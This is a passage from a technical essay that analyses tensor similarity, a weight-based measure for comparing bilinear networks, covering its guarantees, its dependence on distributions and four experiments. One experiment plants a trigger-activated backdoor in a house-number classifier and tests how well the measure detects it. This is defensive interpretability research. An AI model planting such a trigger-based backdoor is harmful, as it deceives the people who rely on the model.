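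*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) explains why this loses nothing. Any such table is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part always contributes zero. For the direct network, the antisymmetric part has entries ½ and −½, which contribute ½x₁x₂ − ½x₂x₁ = 0.

We can also recover the symmetric tensor from the function f. In a layer without constants, the entry for x₁·x₂ must be [f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)]/2, which is ½ here. Each polynomial of a given degree has exactly one symmetric tensor, a fact known as polarisation. For higher degrees, symmetrisation averages over all orders of the inputs.

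### The score and its guarantee

In its simplest form, tensor similarity is the cosine between two symmetrised tensors S and T:

sim(S, T) = ⟨S, T⟩ / (‖S‖ · ‖T‖),

where ⟨S, T⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖S‖ is the square root of ⟨S, S⟩. The score runs from −1 to 1. For a single layer, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that it is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. A cosine is 1 only if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, and because each polynomial has one symmetric tensor, the same must then be true of the functions. The direct, swapped and squares networks therefore all score 1 against one another.

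Scoring exactly 1 on tensor similarity is an equivalence relation, although a threshold below 1 would again break transitivity. Tensor similarity ignores positive multiples, so it doesn't distinguish a classifier from one that doubles all its scores. The two always choose the same class, but with different confidence. If the first gives two classes the scores 1 and 0, softmax turns them into probabilities of 73% and 27%, while the doubled scores give 88% and 12%.

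The larger difficulty is that the guarantee covers only the function a network computes, not the steps it uses. The direct network multiplies its inputs, while the squares network subtracts the square of their difference from the square of their sum. One could reasonably call these different methods, but they score 1 by design. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the measure as verifying whether two parts of a network execute identical internal logic, which is more than the theorem proves. Their motive was to detect replacements that match the original only on the test data, and the measure can do that, but it can't detect a replacement that computes the same polynomial by other steps.

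Comparing parts separately restores some ability to tell the networks apart. The direct network's hidden unit, which computes x₁x₂, scores 0.71 and −0.71 against the squares network's two hidden units. But researchers then have to choose which parts to compare, which means stating a level of detail. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues already compare single outputs and suggest comparing separate paths through a deep network as future work.

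### More than one layer

Each further bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. With 128 inputs, a constant and three layers, the full tensor would have about 8 × 10¹⁶ entries for every output. To avoid building it, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a method from *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025). The method computes the inner product of the tensors for every pair of first-layer units, one from each network. These inner products replace the ordinary dot product in the next layer, and the process repeats up to the output. The computation grows only linearly with the number of layers.

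This method symmetrises each layer separately, not the whole tensor, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose one network squares x₁ and x₂ in its first layer and multiplies the results in its second. Another multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, then squares the result. Both compute x₁²x₂². The first network's hidden units have tensors with entries only for x₁·x₁ and x₂·x₂, while the second's has entries only for x₁·x₂ and x₂·x₁. The inner products between the two networks' tensors are all zero, so the networks score 0, the same as two networks with nothing in common.

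For deep networks, a score of 1 still means that the functions are proportional, but a lower score doesn't show that they differ. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that full symmetrisation would take too much computation. Symmetry invariance and tractability therefore still conflict in these networks, though less severely than in ReLU networks. Checking only whether two networks compute the same function is easier. Two different polynomials almost never agree at a randomly chosen point, so running both networks on a few random inputs would be enough if the arithmetic were exact.

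The measure separates methods only when the difference happens to fall between layers. It gives the two networks a score of 0, which fits their use of different steps, but it still counts direct and squares as the same.

### Scores below 1

The experiments use a weighted version of the cosine, chosen so that ⟨S, T⟩ becomes the average product of the two networks' outputs over Gaussian inputs. For a layer without constants, this average is

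2⟨S, T⟩ + tr(S)·tr(T),

where tr(S) is the sum of S's diagonal entries. The functions x₁² and x₂² score 0 with the simple cosine and ⅓ with the Gaussian one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that the Gaussian version yields a stricter equivalence relation. That can't be right if both versions satisfy the guarantee, because both then give 1 for exactly the same pairs. The choice only affects the scores below 1.

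Those scores are dataset-independent in that they need no sample of inputs, but they still depend on an assumption about how the inputs are distributed. For example, if the inputs have a standard deviation of s, the Gaussian similarity of the functions x and x + x² is 1/√(1 + 3s²), which is 0.99 for s = 0.1, 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.06 for s = 10.

A Gaussian also covers inputs that may be impossible, so a measure based on it can count differences that never occur on valid inputs. If an input can only be 0 or 1, x and x² always agree, but they score 0 because they are different polynomials.

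Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the Gaussian assumption matters. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the networks' outputs on the same distributions. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number is almost never the second-highest, so many of the weights hardly affect the answer but still count towards tensor similarity. Real data often have such regularities, so this exception may matter more than a single case out of nine normally would.

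A commenter on their forum post raised a related worry that, for language models, much of the measured dissimilarity would come from behaviour on random strings. The reply was that showing such differences is a feature, and that one can choose weights that reflect a particular data set. Treating the differences as a feature is reasonable for finding backdoors, but choosing weights this way gives up dataset independence.

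### Four experiments

**Forgetting a digit.** The team trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at a time. They continued training on all ten digits as a control, then removed the 9s and later brought them back. Validation accuracy was between 83% and 85% at every stage. When they compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, the stages fell into two groups, those trained with 9s and those trained without, with almost no similarity between them. CKA and the cosine of the weights showed this pattern much more faintly.

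All these checkpoints came from one training run, which keeps the neurons in the same order, so they hardly test symmetry invariance. A variant of the experiment is better evidence because it used a second network with a different random seed. The team compared the first network with the difference between the second network's tensors before and after it learned the digit 9. The score still dropped when the 9s disappeared and recovered when they returned.

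**Modular addition.** A bilinear layer with 64 hidden units, whose multiplications suit the Clock procedure, learned to add modulo 113 from 60% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on the rest jumped to 100% only much later. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed three phases: the random start, memorization and the final solution. The network kept changing after the jump, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training. Inputs in this task consist of zeros and ones, so some of the measured change may affect only inputs that cannot occur. But the loss reached its minimum only near the end too, which suggests that part of the change affected inputs that can occur.

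The team planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier by training it further so that a small mark in the image triggered a fixed wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary test images remained at 81%. To measure how well each method separated checkpoints from before and after this training, they subtracted the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them.

| Comparison | Separation |
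|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, affected class only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Only someone who already knows the trigger can make the last comparison. Tensor similarity beats the other methods that don't need the trigger, though its lead over the cosine of the weights is modest. The team says in its post that picking the affected class in advance would be cheating, but argues that one can mostly identify the class from the weights. Every comparison also needs an earlier version of the network without the backdoor, and a low score shows only that something changed, not what changed.

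The largest test used a language model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct phases, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's skill at predicting common short phrases changed during most of training, which is consistent with the extra phases, but the team didn't investigate what the phases correspond to.

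One of those other measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs, and in theory it should agree with tensor similarity. The two may have disagreed because they assumed inputs of different sizes, or because the layer-by-layer symmetrisation picked up reorganization that didn't change the function. Until someone finds the cause, the extra phases are weak evidence that tensor similarity detects something real that the other measures miss.

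### The cost of the architecture

Tensor similarity can't be applied to most current models, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call its main limitation. They argue that bilinear networks may prove competitive, and that they are useful for testing interpretability methods even without wide adoption.

The evidence on performance is fairly encouraging. In classifying house numbers, Dooms and colleagues found bilinear networks about two percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks at every depth from one to four layers. In language models, Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reach the same loss in the same training time, but a slightly worse loss on the same amount of data. The language models kept ordinary attention, which is harder to replace.

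In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a researcher replaced both parts in a model with about 500 million parameters. The modified model needed about 4% more data than the ordinary version to reach the same loss. Smaller models did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for ordinary attention. The researcher's estimate ranges from 15% worse to 10% better. The 500-million-parameter model also normalized its queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so the theory doesn't fully cover it.

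If the penalty stays this small, developers could use bilinear networks for specific tasks where reliability matters more than general ability, as the same post proposes. This doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether GPT-2 and Pythia work the same way. Training a bilinear network to imitate each of them would produce two new networks, and a comparison of those would apply to GPT-2 and Pythia only if one first showed that each imitation works like its original.
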